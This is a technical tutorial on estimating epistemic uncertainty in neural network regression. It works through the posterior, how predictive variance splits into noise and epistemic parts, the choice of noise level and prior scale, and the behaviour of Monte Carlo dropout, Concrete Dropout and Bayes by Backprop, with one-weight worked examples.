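# Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for epistemic uncertainty in neural network regression

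## What uncertainty a regression network should report

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number, such as the stress at a point in a metal part or the distance from a camera to a wall. Ordinary training produces one set of weights (the network's adjustable numbers), so the network gives one prediction for each input and no indication of how far off it might be. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. The more the predictions from the plausible sets differ, the less certain the result. David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out this approach in the 1990s, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rank it as the most principled framework in the field.

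Disagreement among plausible networks measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function that links input to outcome. More data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes themselves, such as slight differences between repeated measurements of the same steel part, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. A network trained only on steel should have epistemic uncertainty about aluminium.

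Nobody can compute the distribution over weights exactly for a network of practical size. Monte Carlo dropout (published in 2016), Bayes by Backprop (2015) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal applied to networks in 1995, approximate it. They differ in how much computation they need and in the shapes of uncertainty they can produce. Some choices made before applying any of these methods can by themselves change the reported uncertainty by a large factor.

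### The model and Bayes' rule

Write f(x; w) for the network's output at input x when its weights are w. The training data D consist of N pairs (x, y). The standard model takes each outcome to be the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

y = f(x; w) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

For every choice of w, this model assigns a probability density to the outcomes in the data. Statisticians call that density, read as a function of w, the likelihood p(D | w). Its logarithm is

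log p(D | w) = −(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + a constant

so the weights that maximise the likelihood are the ones that minimise the squared error. Ordinary training is a stripped-down version of the Bayesian calculation, as Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, show on the way to comparing all three methods on stress in materials. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, fits in too: it has the same effect as adding the logarithm of a Gaussian prior.

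The prior p(w) is the probability distribution placed on the weights before any data arrive. Most people use independent normal distributions centred on zero. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the reason, which is modest: the weights of trained networks tend to be small and to cluster around zero, and hardly anyone can say what an individual weight in a black box ought to be. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data are taken into account:

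p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it is an integral over all possible settings of the weights. The network is non-linear in its weights, so no formula solves the integral, and there are too many weights to evaluate it on a grid. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of 50 units has 151 weights and biases, so a grid with just ten values for each would need 10¹⁵¹ evaluations.

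With a single weight and a linear function, the difficulty disappears, and that makes a useful test case. Take the model y = wx + noise, with prior w ~ N(0, 1) and noise variance 0.25, and suppose the observation y = 2 at x = 1 turns up n times. The log posterior is

−w²/2 − n(2 − w)²/(2 × 0.25) = −½(1 + 4n)w² + 8nw + a constant

which is the logarithm of a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 + 4n) and mean 8n/(1 + 4n).

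| Observations n | Posterior mean of w | Posterior variance of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.0025 |

The variance falls roughly as one over the number of observations. Any approximate method can be run on this one-weight model and checked against the last column, and some fail this check.

### Splitting the variance

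To predict the outcome y* at a new input x*, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the posterior predictive. Its variance splits into two parts, and the derivation is short. Fix one set of weights. The outcome then has mean f(x*; w) and variance σ², so the average of its square is σ² + f². Now average over the posterior, writing E for that average. The mean square becomes E(σ²) + E(f²) and the mean becomes E(f). Variance is mean square minus squared mean, hence

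Var(y*) = E(σ²) + E(f²) − E(f)² = E(σ²) + Var(f)

Total variance equals the average noise variance plus the variance of f across the posterior. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call the noise term aleatoric and the variance of f epistemic, as is standard. In the one-weight model with n = 1, a prediction at x = 1 has noise variance 0.25 and epistemic variance 0.2, for a total of 0.45. After 100 observations the total is 0.2525, nearly all of it noise.

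Variance is the natural measure of uncertainty for regression with squared error, although information theorists prefer entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the measure from the loss. The single prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. A different loss would call for a different measure.

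All three methods estimate Var(f) by drawing T sets of weights, running the network on x* with each set, and taking the variance of the T outputs. They differ only in how they obtain the weights.

- Monte Carlo dropout trains a network while switching units off at random, and goes on switching them off at prediction time, so that each random pattern amounts to a different set of weights.
- Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a spread for every weight and draws each weight from its own normal distribution.
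- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface in weight space and records where it stands at intervals.

Suppose four weight sets predict 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 at some input, and each comes with noise variance 0.25. The mean prediction is 1.3. The squared deviations from it average 0.05, which is the epistemic variance, and the total is 0.30. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give this calculation as a formula for dropout, but nothing in it depends on dropout:

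Var(y*) ≈ (1/T) Σ fₜ² − ((1/T) Σ fₜ)² + (1/T) Σ σₜ²

Four samples are far too few in practice. If the outputs are roughly normal and the draws are independent, a variance estimated from T samples has a relative error of about √(2/(T − 1)), which is 47% for ten samples and 14% for a hundred.

Readers of a plot should check which variance its shaded band shows. A band for the function uses Var(f) alone, while a band for new outcomes must also include the noise variance. In the one-weight model with n = 100, the 95% band for the function is about ±0.1, and only some 15% of new outcomes would land inside it. Both bands are valid. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) typically leaves observation noise out of its Bayesian network's predictions in order to examine model uncertainty.

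### Which data reduce it

"More data would reduce it" needs a qualification, and a slightly larger example brings it out. The line model is f(x) = a + bx, with independent N(0, 1) priors on a and b and noise variance 0.25 as before. It has one observation at x = 1 and one at x = 2. The posterior is again exactly normal. Its inverse covariance matrix is the prior's plus four times the sum, over the observations, of the outer product of (1, x) with itself. That gives

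Var(a) = 21/45, Var(b) = 9/45, Cov(a, b) = −12/45

and therefore

Var(f(x)) = (21 − 24x + 9x²)/45

In a linear model with known noise, the inputs affect the variance but the observed values of y do not. The epistemic variance is 0.13 at x = 1 and 0.20 at x = 2, dips to 0.11 between them, and climbs to 1.53 at x = 4. The covariance between a and b is strongly negative because the line has to pass near the two data points, so a higher intercept requires a lower slope. A method that ignores this covariance cannot give the correct variance at every x.

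The last layer of a real network has the same structure as the line model, since its output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units' activations. *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations (2019)* trains a network normally and then does exact Bayesian regression on those activations. The epistemic variance is zᵀVz, where z is the vector of activations and V is the posterior covariance. This is the line model's formula with z in place of (1, x).

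If all n observations are instead at x = 1, they carry information about a + b but not about how that sum divides between intercept and slope. The epistemic variance at x = 2 is then 0.5 + 4.5/(1 + 8n), which never falls below 0.5 however large n is. When n is large, one more observation at x = 2 would reduce this variance to about 0.17.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this point. In its construction, every training example has the same input, where the labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the label at a second input. The uncertainty about the second label is entirely epistemic by the field's usual information measure. No amount of training data reduces it, but a single observation at the second input removes it. Kendall and Gal's familiar definition of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty "which can be explained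 away given enough data", therefore holds only if the data come from the inputs where the model is uncertain. The safe definition for regression is the variance of the predicted mean across plausible networks, which can be computed and which more data usually reduces.

The variance of f also leaves out any error that every network in the model shares. In the one-weight model, f(0) is zero for every w, so the epistemic variance at x = 0 is zero even if the true value there is 3. Haußmann and colleagues treat this misspecification as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty, which only a richer model can reduce. The noise term also depends on the model. A die roll is random in a model that ignores how the die left the hand, but a model that tracked every detail of its motion could predict the result. The noise variance a network outputs is therefore an estimate, and Bickford Smith and colleagues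 stress that it is not guaranteed to match the scatter in the actual data.

### Choosing the noise variance

Sometimes the noise variance σ² is known, either from an instrument's specification or because the experimenter generated the data. When it isn't, a single constant can be learned, and many people tune it along with the weights. Goan and Fookes describe the fully Bayesian approach, which treats σ² as an unknown with its own prior. Djupskås and colleagues did this with a Gamma prior on the noise in their Bayesian network.

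The assumed noise variance σ² affects epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. In the one-weight model, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n/σ²). With four observations, it is 0.2 for σ² = 1, 0.059 for σ² = 0.25 and 0.0025 for σ² = 0.01, an eighty-fold range from the same data and prior. Two papers that assume different noise levels will therefore report different epistemic uncertainties even if both compute the posterior exactly.

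The noise may also vary with the input. Kendall and Gal's example is estimating depth from a photograph: an image full of texture and strong vanishing lines should permit a confident answer, and a picture of a blank wall should not. Their network has two outputs, the prediction f and the logarithm of the noise variance, s = log σ². Each training point contributes

½ e^(−s) (y − f)² + ½ s

to the loss. A large s shrinks the penalty for a bad prediction, and the ½ s term charges for doing so. Nobody has to supply labels for the noise, because the errors themselves train the second output. They train it well only if they are honest errors. For a single point the loss is smallest when e^s equals the squared error, so a network large enough to pass exactly through its training points can drive its estimated noise towards zero. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression (2026)* lists this variance overfitting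 alongside optimisation and representation problems in networks that predict both a mean and a variance, though the optimisation trouble mostly did not appear in its own experiments.

An input-dependent noise output cannot replace an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It learns the scatter where there are data, and Kendall and Gal found that it could not identify inputs unlike anything in the training set. They also argue that very large datasets remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, so the noise is the part worth modelling. That is reasonable for a million similar photographs, but much less so for the few hundred computationally intensive simulations an engineer may have.

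### Choosing the prior scale

The default N(0, 1) prior on every weight is a poor choice for a deep network. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that with 4 hidden layers of 50 units it gives the network's output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, which is far too large for data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

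The variance can be calculated layer by layer for ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. At x = 0 only the biases contribute to the first layer, so each unit there has an input of variance 1. A ReLU halves the mean square of its input. Each unit in the next layer adds up 50 ReLU outputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance 1, plus its own bias, so its variance is 1 + 25 × 1 = 26. The layer after that has a variance of 1 + 25 × 26 = 651. After two more steps, the output has a variance of 406,901 and a standard deviation of 638, which is the order of magnitude that Foong and colleagues give.

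Dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer fixes this. The prior is then N(0, σ_w²/N_in), where σ_w² is a constant of order one. With σ_w² = 1, the factor of 25 becomes one half, and the variances are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.94. The output's prior standard deviation is 1.4, regardless of layer width.

With enough data and a well-specified model, the prior has little effect on the posterior. Haußmann and colleagues note that the posterior remains sensitive to the prior when samples are small, which is when epistemic uncertainty is of most interest. One option they describe is empirical Bayes, which picks the prior's scale by maximising p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. By contrast, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that predictive performance barely depended on the prior scale. But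 they mainly tested image and film-review classifiers with plenty of data, so their result is weak evidence that the scale is unimportant for a regression curve in a region without data.

### What to compare a method against

There are two good stand-ins for the exact posterior when judging an approximation. The first is the Gaussian process that a network approaches as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The output of a wide layer tends towards a normal distribution because it is a sum of many small independent contributions, provided the prior variance shrinks with the input count as above. With Gaussian noise, the posterior of a Gaussian process can be computed by matrix algebra, without sampling. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*,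 extended the result from one hidden layer to deep networks and recommended that tests of a Bayesian network routinely include a comparison with the matching Gaussian process.

Those results concerned the prior, but Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior also converges for any likelihood that is continuous, bounded and dependent on the weights only through the network's outputs, as it is with Gaussian noise. They checked the proof by rejection sampling, which draws weights from the prior and keeps each draw with a probability proportional to its likelihood. Two million draws for a three-hidden-layer network left 3,187 accepted samples at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000, and the posterior mean and covariance moved steadily towards those of the Gaussian process as the width grew. Rejection sampling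 is exact, but it kept fewer than one draw in 200 even on a tiny dataset, so it is impractical for anything larger.

Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are the other reference. In theory they converge on the true posterior of the finite network, but in practice they require a huge amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. For small networks, the two references can be checked against each other. Foong and colleagues found them almost indistinguishable for a network with 50 hidden units on a two-dimensional regression problem.

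A Gaussian process is a valid reference only if it is the limit of the network under test. Djupskås and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout in a ReLU network with a Gaussian process that used a general-purpose kernel (the function that sets how smooth its curves are) and with a sampled Bayesian neural network with tanh units. Neither gives the exact posterior of the dropout network, though both are sensible models of the data and the contrast with dropout is informative.

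Researchers can test a method's uncertainty in two ways. One is fidelity, or how closely the method's predictive distribution matches that of the reference posterior. The other is how well its stated uncertainty matches its actual prediction errors, which researchers measure with coverage and similar scores on held-out data. The exact posterior is only as good as the prior, noise level and architecture behind it, so a method that approximates it closely may still do badly on the second test, and a poor approximation may happen to do well.

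Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) give an example of this in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. They fitted the curve 0.1x³ with no training points between −1 and 1, using one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and N(0, 1) priors. By the arithmetic above, that prior gives the network's output a standard deviation of about 5 at the origin, where the true curve is flat and close to zero. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo returned a wide band across the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximation that needs less computation, returned the same mean with a far narrower band. Its average log-likelihood on test data, which is higher when a model puts more probability on the observed values, was −0.25, against −0.42 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Probabilistic backpropagation scored better because the true curve happened to lie where its posterior had wrongly concentrated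 probability.

Yao and colleagues addressed this by building a second dataset on which the exact posterior is well calibrated, so that a bad score there points to bad inference. Real data come with no such guarantee, and a good test score on them doesn't show that the method computed the correct posterior.

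## How to run Monte Carlo dropout, and what it assumes

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. After training, the network normally uses every unit, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropping them at random during prediction. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, promised uncertainty from existing models "for free". Most of the method's appeal is that anyone who already trains with dropout can get an error band with a few more lines of code.

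### The procedure

1. Insert dropout layers and train as usual, minimising squared error plus weight decay.
2. At prediction time, leave dropout on and put everything else in its prediction setting. Many libraries have one switch for both, and that switch also changes how batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations) behaves.
3. Run the new input x* through the network T times. Each time, draw a new random pattern of dropped units, known as a mask.
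4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and take their variance to get the epistemic variance.
5. Add the noise variance σ² if the band should cover new outcomes as well as the function.

The last step, adding the noise, is easy to forget. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) adds it before counting how many test observations fall inside the band.

Most libraries divide the surviving outputs by 1 − p, which keeps a layer's average output the same whether or not dropout is on. Plots of whole curves work best with one mask for all the inputs in a pass. A fresh mask for every input leaves the variance at each point unchanged but makes the individual curves jagged, because neighbouring points no longer share a network.

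### The variational argument

None of those steps involves a prior or a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, a paper that appeared at a conference the next year, argued that both are there implicitly, because dropout training is a form of variational inference. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

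KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)]

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D). There is a way around this:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side of the first line does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO (evidence lower bound, where the evidence is p(D)) must lower the divergence from the posterior. The ELBO can never exceed log p(D).

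Dropout corresponds to an unusual choice of the approximate posterior q. Let M be a layer's weight matrix, whose column j holds the weights leaving unit j. A draw from q keeps column j with probability 1 − p and otherwise sets it to zero. With 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ possible matrices for a given M. Training adjusts the entries of M while p stays fixed.

With this q, the ELBO turns into the usual training loss. Its expected log-likelihood is an average over all masks, and one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of that average. With Gaussian noise, the estimate is just the squared error of a network with dropout on. For the KL term, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each fixed weight value with a very narrow normal distribution around it. They showed that for a wide layer the term then comes to about ½(1 − p)l²‖M‖², plus parts that do not depend on M. Here ‖M‖² is the sum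 of the squared weights and 1/l is the prior standard deviation of each weight. After multiplying through by σ²/N, the quantity to minimise is

(1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + ((1 − p) l² σ² / 2N) ‖M‖²

which is squared error with dropout plus weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani described the model behind it as a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes each feeding the next. They stressed that the result applies to dropout exactly as people already use it.

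### What noise level the weight decay implies

If the training loss has a penalty λ‖M‖², matching it to the second term gives

1/σ² = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ)

The left side is the noise precision. Gal and Ghahramani write p instead of 1 − p because their p is the probability of keeping a unit. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.0001, l = 1 and p = 0.1, the precision is 4.5 and the noise variance is 0.22.

Software conventions can change the implied precision without warning. The formula assumes that the loss contains half the mean squared error, so with the full mean squared error the denominator is Nλ. If the library divides surviving units by 1 − p, the stored weights equal (1 − p)M and the precision becomes l²/(2Nλ(1 − p)). This raises the precision by about 10% at p = 0.05 and by a factor of four at p = 0.5. The weight decay λ also has to shrink as 1/N, because with a fixed λ the implied noise variance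 grows with N, even though collecting more data does not make an instrument noisier.

The precision also depends on the square of l, which the user chooses. For most of their benchmark datasets, Gal and Ghahramani set l to 0.01, which gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 100. They then searched for the noise precision that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data and used the formula to set the weight decay. In practice, the formula is more useful for calculating the weight decay from a noise level than for estimating the noise level.

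### Layers, rate and number of passes

The derivation puts dropout before every weight layer, including the first, so it also drops inputs. Most people apply dropout to fewer layers. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the common implementation as a dropout layer after each fully connected layer. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses a recurrent network, which processes a time series step by step, and masks the inputs of all its intermediate layers. Djupskås and colleagues dropped only hidden units, at a rate of 0.15. They reasoned that with only a few input features, losing one disrupts the whole input, and that dropout at the output adds randomness that is hard to interpret.

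There is direct evidence against applying dropout to the inputs. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) let networks learn a separate dropout rate for each layer, and the input layer's rate fell to essentially zero on every benchmark regression dataset they used. However, a layer without dropout has a single fixed set of weights, so it contributes no uncertainty of its own. The same is true of every bias in the network.

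No dropout rate works as a general default. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.1 or 0.2 in networks with 1,024 units per layer, and 0.05 or 0.005 in networks with 50 units on small datasets. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most applications either fix the rate arbitrarily, often at 0.5, or run a grid search. In the image classification experiments of *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but badly on the much larger ImageNet, where the experiments used 0.05. Pasparakis and colleagues compared 16 dropout settings for their stress fields.

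Many of these searches choose the dropout rate for accurate predictions rather than accurate error bands. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) found a clear peak in accuracy at dropout rates between 8% and 18% and settled on 12.5%. That is sensible for a classifier, but it does not show that the spread of predictions at 12.5% is the right size.

The number of passes is easy to choose. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Ten may be enough for the mean, but they give only a rough estimate of the variance. With 1,000 passes, the relative error of the variance estimate falls to 4.5%. Each pass takes as much computation as one full prediction, although the passes can run in parallel.

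### One weight, dropped one time in ten

The one-weight model, with its observation of y = 2 at x = 1 repeated n times, shows what a fixed rate does to the spread. Apply dropout to the single input with p = 0.1, rescale survivors, and ignore weight decay. The output at x = 1 is w/0.9 nine times in ten and zero otherwise. Its mean is w and its variance is w²p/(1 − p) = w²/9. Averaged over masks, the total squared error on the n observations is

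n [(2 − w)² + w²/9]

The minimum is at w = 1.8. The network then outputs 2 or 0, with mean 1.8, variance 1.8²/9 = 0.36 and standard deviation 0.60. The number of observations multiplies both terms, so it doesn't change where the minimum is.

The same thing happens in any network. For a random output f, the average of (y − f)² is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of f. Dropout training therefore penalises both misfit and spread at every training point, and more data raise both penalties in the same proportion. In ordinary variational inference, the KL term rewards spread and does not grow with n, so q narrows as data accumulate. When p is fixed, the part of the KL term that depends on p is constant, so it no longer rewards spread.

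Restoring weight decay does not help. If the N(0, 1) prior sets its strength, the surviving weight becomes the exact posterior mean, 8n/(1 + 4n), and the standard deviation is 0.3 times that.

| Observations n | Exact standard deviation | Dropout, no weight decay | Dropout, weight decay from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

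With weight decay, the spread from dropout grows as data are added. With no data, the fitted weight is zero, so dropout gives a standard deviation of 0, while the exact value is 1.

A single weight is an extreme case, since dropping it wipes out the whole prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, solved the version with K units, each feeding one output through its own weight. If ȳ is the average outcome, the variance after training is

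Var(f) = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

For K = 1, p = 0.1 and ȳ = 2, the formula again gives a variance of 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. The formula depends on K but not on n or the noise level. With ten units the standard deviation is 0.21, and with a hundred it is 0.07. Yet the exact posterior for the function is unchanged if each of the hundred weights has prior variance 1/100, because their sum has the same N(0, 1) prior as before. The spread is also proportional to ȳ. If the observation were 20 instead of 2, the one-weight network's standard deviation would be 6, although the exact posterior's would not change.

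Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 units and 3,200 outcomes centred on 10. At p = 0.2, the variance was 0.058 when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10, compared with a predicted 0.050 for both. At p = 0.5, the variances were 0.214 and 0.249. Under a flat prior, the exact standard deviation of the mean would be about 0.018 for the less noisy data and 0.18 for the noisier data. Dropout at p = 0.2 gave standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.28, which were far too large for the less noisy data and, by luck, fairly close for the noisier data.

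Networks with several layers behaved similarly. On a noisy constant function, a network with a bias in its last layer learned to set all its weights to zero and store the constant in the bias, so its predicted uncertainty was zero. Without the bias, the uncertainty band had constant width and grew with p. On noise-free curves, the band was wider where the curve was higher. Non-linear layers after the last dropout can weaken this dependence on the curve's height, so Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout in the inner layers when outputs vary a lot.

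The linear formula is exact, and its dependence on p also appeared in Verdoja and Kyrki's non-linear networks. In an apparent exception, Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and found that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. They took this as a sign that the dropout model was converging to the Gaussian process it approximates, but they compared only two neighbouring rates on one small dataset.

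### Is it Bayesian?

Ian Osband did the linear analysis first, in a 2016 workshop paper with "the Dangers of Dropout" in its title, and Verdoja and Kyrki later corrected its fitted weights. Osband argued that dropout captures risk, the variability that remains under a fixed model, rather than uncertainty about which model is right. The distinction matters for a program that learns by trial and error, which should explore where it can learn something. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many of the most popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decisions. Dropout may not capture risk either, since the spread barely responded to a tenfold change in the noise in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiments.

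Another objection is that the KL term in the dropout derivation is undefined, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) pointed out in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. The dropout q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight matrices, and a normal prior gives any finite set zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani's narrow normal distributions are one fix, and Gal's thesis has another, which rounds both distributions to a common grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both fixes lead to the same limit once a constant that grows to infinity is subtracted, and they named this limit the quasi-KL divergence.

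So the algorithm optimises a well-defined objective, and dropout's training gradients are correct for it. But that objective is no longer guaranteed to lie below log p(D), so a higher value is not evidence for a better prior scale or noise level. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people have to find those settings by grid search on validation data.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude fairly firmly in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They tested it on a regression with ten fixed basis functions and known noise, whose exact posterior has a closed form. Dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions in this model. None of them was the true one, so the true model had probability zero under dropout, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own independent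 normal distribution, and 0.8 for a normal distribution with full covariance.

Any finite set of samples has infinite divergence from the posterior, even samples drawn exactly from it, so the infinite value alone is not a reason to reject Monte Carlo dropout. For regression, the more serious problem is that the data cannot move the 1,024 functions independently, because each uses the same fitted weight vector with some entries set to zero. Their spread therefore reflects the size of the weights, not how well the data constrain them.

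Le Folgoc and colleagues also interpret dropout using a model that has an on/off switch for every weight, with a prior probability p that each switch is off. In this interpretation, dropout makes a single best guess at the weights and samples the switches from their prior, never updating them. This explains the flat column in the table. In the one-weight model with the weight at 2, one observation of y = 2 should cut the probability that the switch is off from 0.1 to about 1 in 27,000, but dropout leaves it at 0.1.

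### Choosing the rate from the data

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply to much of this that p is meant to be tuned. In the one-weight model with no weight decay, dropout matches the exact variance if p is 0.053 at n = 1, 0.0061 at n = 10 and 0.0006 at n = 100. Users usually choose p by training a network for each candidate rate and keeping the rate with the best log-likelihood on held-out data.

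Every candidate dropout rate needs its own training run, and if each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. Held-out outcomes test the total variance. At n = 100 in the one-weight model, the epistemic part is 1% of the total, so held-out outcomes provide very little evidence about whether that part is right. Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout's variance did not resemble the noise even after they tuned the settings and used the known noise level in the loss.

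*Concrete Dropout* replaces the search with gradient descent. Gal and colleagues start from the observation that a network with fixed p can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which ruins the fit. So they treat p as part of q and restore the term that the fixed-p derivation drops as constant. For a layer with K units dropping at rate p, the KL term is

½(1 − p) l² ‖M‖² − K H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

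H(p) is the entropy of the on/off choice, and it is largest at p = 0.5. The training loss contains this KL term divided by N. In a wide layer or with little data, the entropy moves p towards 0.5. As N grows, the data term outweighs it and p falls towards zero.

A technical obstacle is that an on/off choice has no useful gradient with respect to p. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth stand-in. They draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

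z = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

When t is small, z is almost always close to 1 (drop) or 0 (keep), and it is close to 1 with probability about p. Because z varies smoothly with p, ordinary backpropagation can adjust p along with the weights. The paper's implementation takes about 20 lines of code.

Gal, Hron and Kendall tested Concrete Dropout on the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 data points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4. The epistemic standard deviation also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. This counters the criticism that the spread of dropout's predictions cannot respond to the amount of data.

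We can also use the linear model to check whether the spread falls at the right speed. We give each of the hundred weights a prior variance of 1/100, so that the exact posterior is the same as for one weight, and choose the weights and p together to minimise the *Concrete Dropout* objective.

| Observations n | Learned rate p | Dropout standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
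| 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

With a hundred units, the learned dropout rate barely falls until there are many observations, because the entropy of the units outweighs the data. The spread is less than a third of the correct value with one observation and more than six times the correct value with a thousand. With a single weight, the learned rate is already 0.0017 after one observation, and the standard deviation is 0.07 when it should be 0.45. How fast the uncertainty shrinks therefore still depends on the width of the network.

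A learned dropout rate is also the same for every input. Foong and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the variance from dropout is a convex function of the input at any rate.

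## How to run Bayes by Backprop, and what it assumes

Bayes by Backprop learns a separate measure of uncertainty for every weight, whereas dropout has only one number per layer. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced the method, which replaces each fixed weight with a normal distribution and trains its mean and standard deviation. The distributions are independent, so the approximate posterior is a mean-field Gaussian. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed much the same method in 1993, and Alex Graves returned to it in 2011. Blundell and colleagues made the gradients unbiased and removed the need for a normal prior.

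### The training step

Each weight has a mean μ and a second parameter ρ, which sets the weight's standard deviation s:

s = log(1 + exp(ρ))

Gradient descent can push ρ to any value, and s stays positive. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for every weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + sε.
3. Run a batch of data through the network with these weights and compute the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood plus a KL term.
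4. Backpropagate to get g, the derivative of the loss with respect to w, just as in ordinary training. The gradient for μ is g, and the gradient for ρ is gε/(1 + exp(−ρ)). Where μ and ρ also appear directly in the KL term, add those derivatives.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients.

Modern software does step 4 automatically. Prediction works as it does with dropout, except that each pass draws a fresh set of weights from the learned distributions.

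### Where the loss comes from

The loss is the ELBO with its sign reversed. The link between the ELBO and the posterior follows from Bayes' rule: replacing log p(w | D) in the KL divergence with log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D) gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

and the first two terms on the right are the loss. For regression with an N(0, 1) prior on every weight, they come to

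(1/2σ²) Σ E_q[(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²] + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²)

where the first sum runs over training points and the second over weights. The μ² part is weight decay. The −log s² part grows without limit as s approaches zero, which stops a weight from collapsing to a single value. Dropout at a fixed rate has no such term.

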